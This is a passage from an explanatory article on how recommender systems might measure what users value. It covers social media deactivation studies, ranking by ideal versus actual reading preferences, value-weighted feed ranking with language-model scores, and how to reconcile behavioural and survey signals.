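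The exact figures are less certain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. On average, participants thought the mass deactivation from Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, which may have made some of them answer less carefully. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively. When the researchers asked a simpler question, whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. In the experiment with money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users valued the platform's existence negatively. Both methods indicate that many people feel trapped, but the share is higher for Instagram in the first and for TikTok in the second.

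An app's value to one person also depends on which apps other people use. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. A log of one person's behaviour can't show this difference, because it records only the choices she made while her friends were still on TikTok.

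### Ranking by what people would like to want

A service could also ask people about their second-order desires and rank by the answers. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people two questions about each of 52 news articles: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They trained one model for each question to predict people's answers from how they reacted to other articles.

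In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles. The researchers then recommended each person one of ten other articles, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. Participants said whether they wanted to read the recommended article, but everyone had to read it, so the later ratings didn't come only from people who wanted to read it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All ratings are out of 7.

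| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This is some of the best evidence that these qualities can be measured separately. People enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but thought their time better spent, which suggests that the questions didn't all measure one general feeling about the article. The ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. People also said they would pay 19% more for the service that followed their ideals.

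The benefits may be smaller in ordinary use. A person who says she would ideally read about pensions may feel obliged to say afterwards that it left her better off, whether or not she learned anything. Nobody had to pay the price they named or come back, and one article is a short trial. Both kinds of recommendation did better than a random one on every measure, so following people's actual preferences still left them feeling better off than not personalising.

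In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ask users about their general values, because giving an ideal rating for every article would be tiresome. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of the 19 basic values used in Epstein and colleagues' study of X. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. Each score is multiplied by the weight for that value, and the post's rank depends on the sum. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a friend's record-breaking charity run might score 4 on both, for a total of 2. A post about visiting a sick neighbour that scores 3 on caring and 0 on achievement would rank higher, with a total of 3.

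The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical person's were. To test the ranking, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 141 X users a questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, they then showed each person two versions of their own feed, one ranked by X and the other by one of the person's top values, and asked which contained more of that value. People picked the right feed 76% of the time, and 37% of them were right in all four rounds, compared with 6% expected from guessing. Everyone recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature, but people did no better than chance on feeds ranked by the value of not upsetting others.

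In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The more values they adjusted, the harder the result was to recognise, though this effect levelled off. The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's own. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.06.

These tests show that a feed can visibly reflect the values a person chooses, but not whether people are more satisfied with such a feed or approve of it after a month. The sliders may help, because people can set them for the feed they want to see, which may differ from their general values.

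### Which signal to believe

Suppose the viewer with the dripping tap says in a survey that last night was a waste of time, but opens the app every few days for the next year and would want $50 to give it up for a month. Agarwal and colleagues' method might count her steady visits as evidence of value, and the usual economic measure would value a month's access at $50. Her survey answer suggests the opposite, but Milli and colleagues' anchor shows no problem if she never presses "See less often".

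More data of the same kinds wouldn't show whether the four can be measured apart, because each method depends on an assumption that its own data can't confirm. Surveys assume that people know what they think and report it. The anchor model assumes that a button has a particular meaning, and the return-visit model assumes that impulses fade quickly. A price reflects what someone values only if she can foresee life without the service, and a feed ranked by her stated ideals will suit her only if those ideals are her own.

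Researchers can test some of these assumptions against other data. They could ask people who pressed "See less often" why they did, or check whether the sessions that bring people back a week later are the ones they said they were glad of when asked the next day. Each check relies on another signal, which rests on assumptions of its own, but by Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between such different methods would be good evidence. When the methods still disagree, the designer has to decide whether the service should follow what a person does when she opens the app at night or what she says in a survey the next morning.
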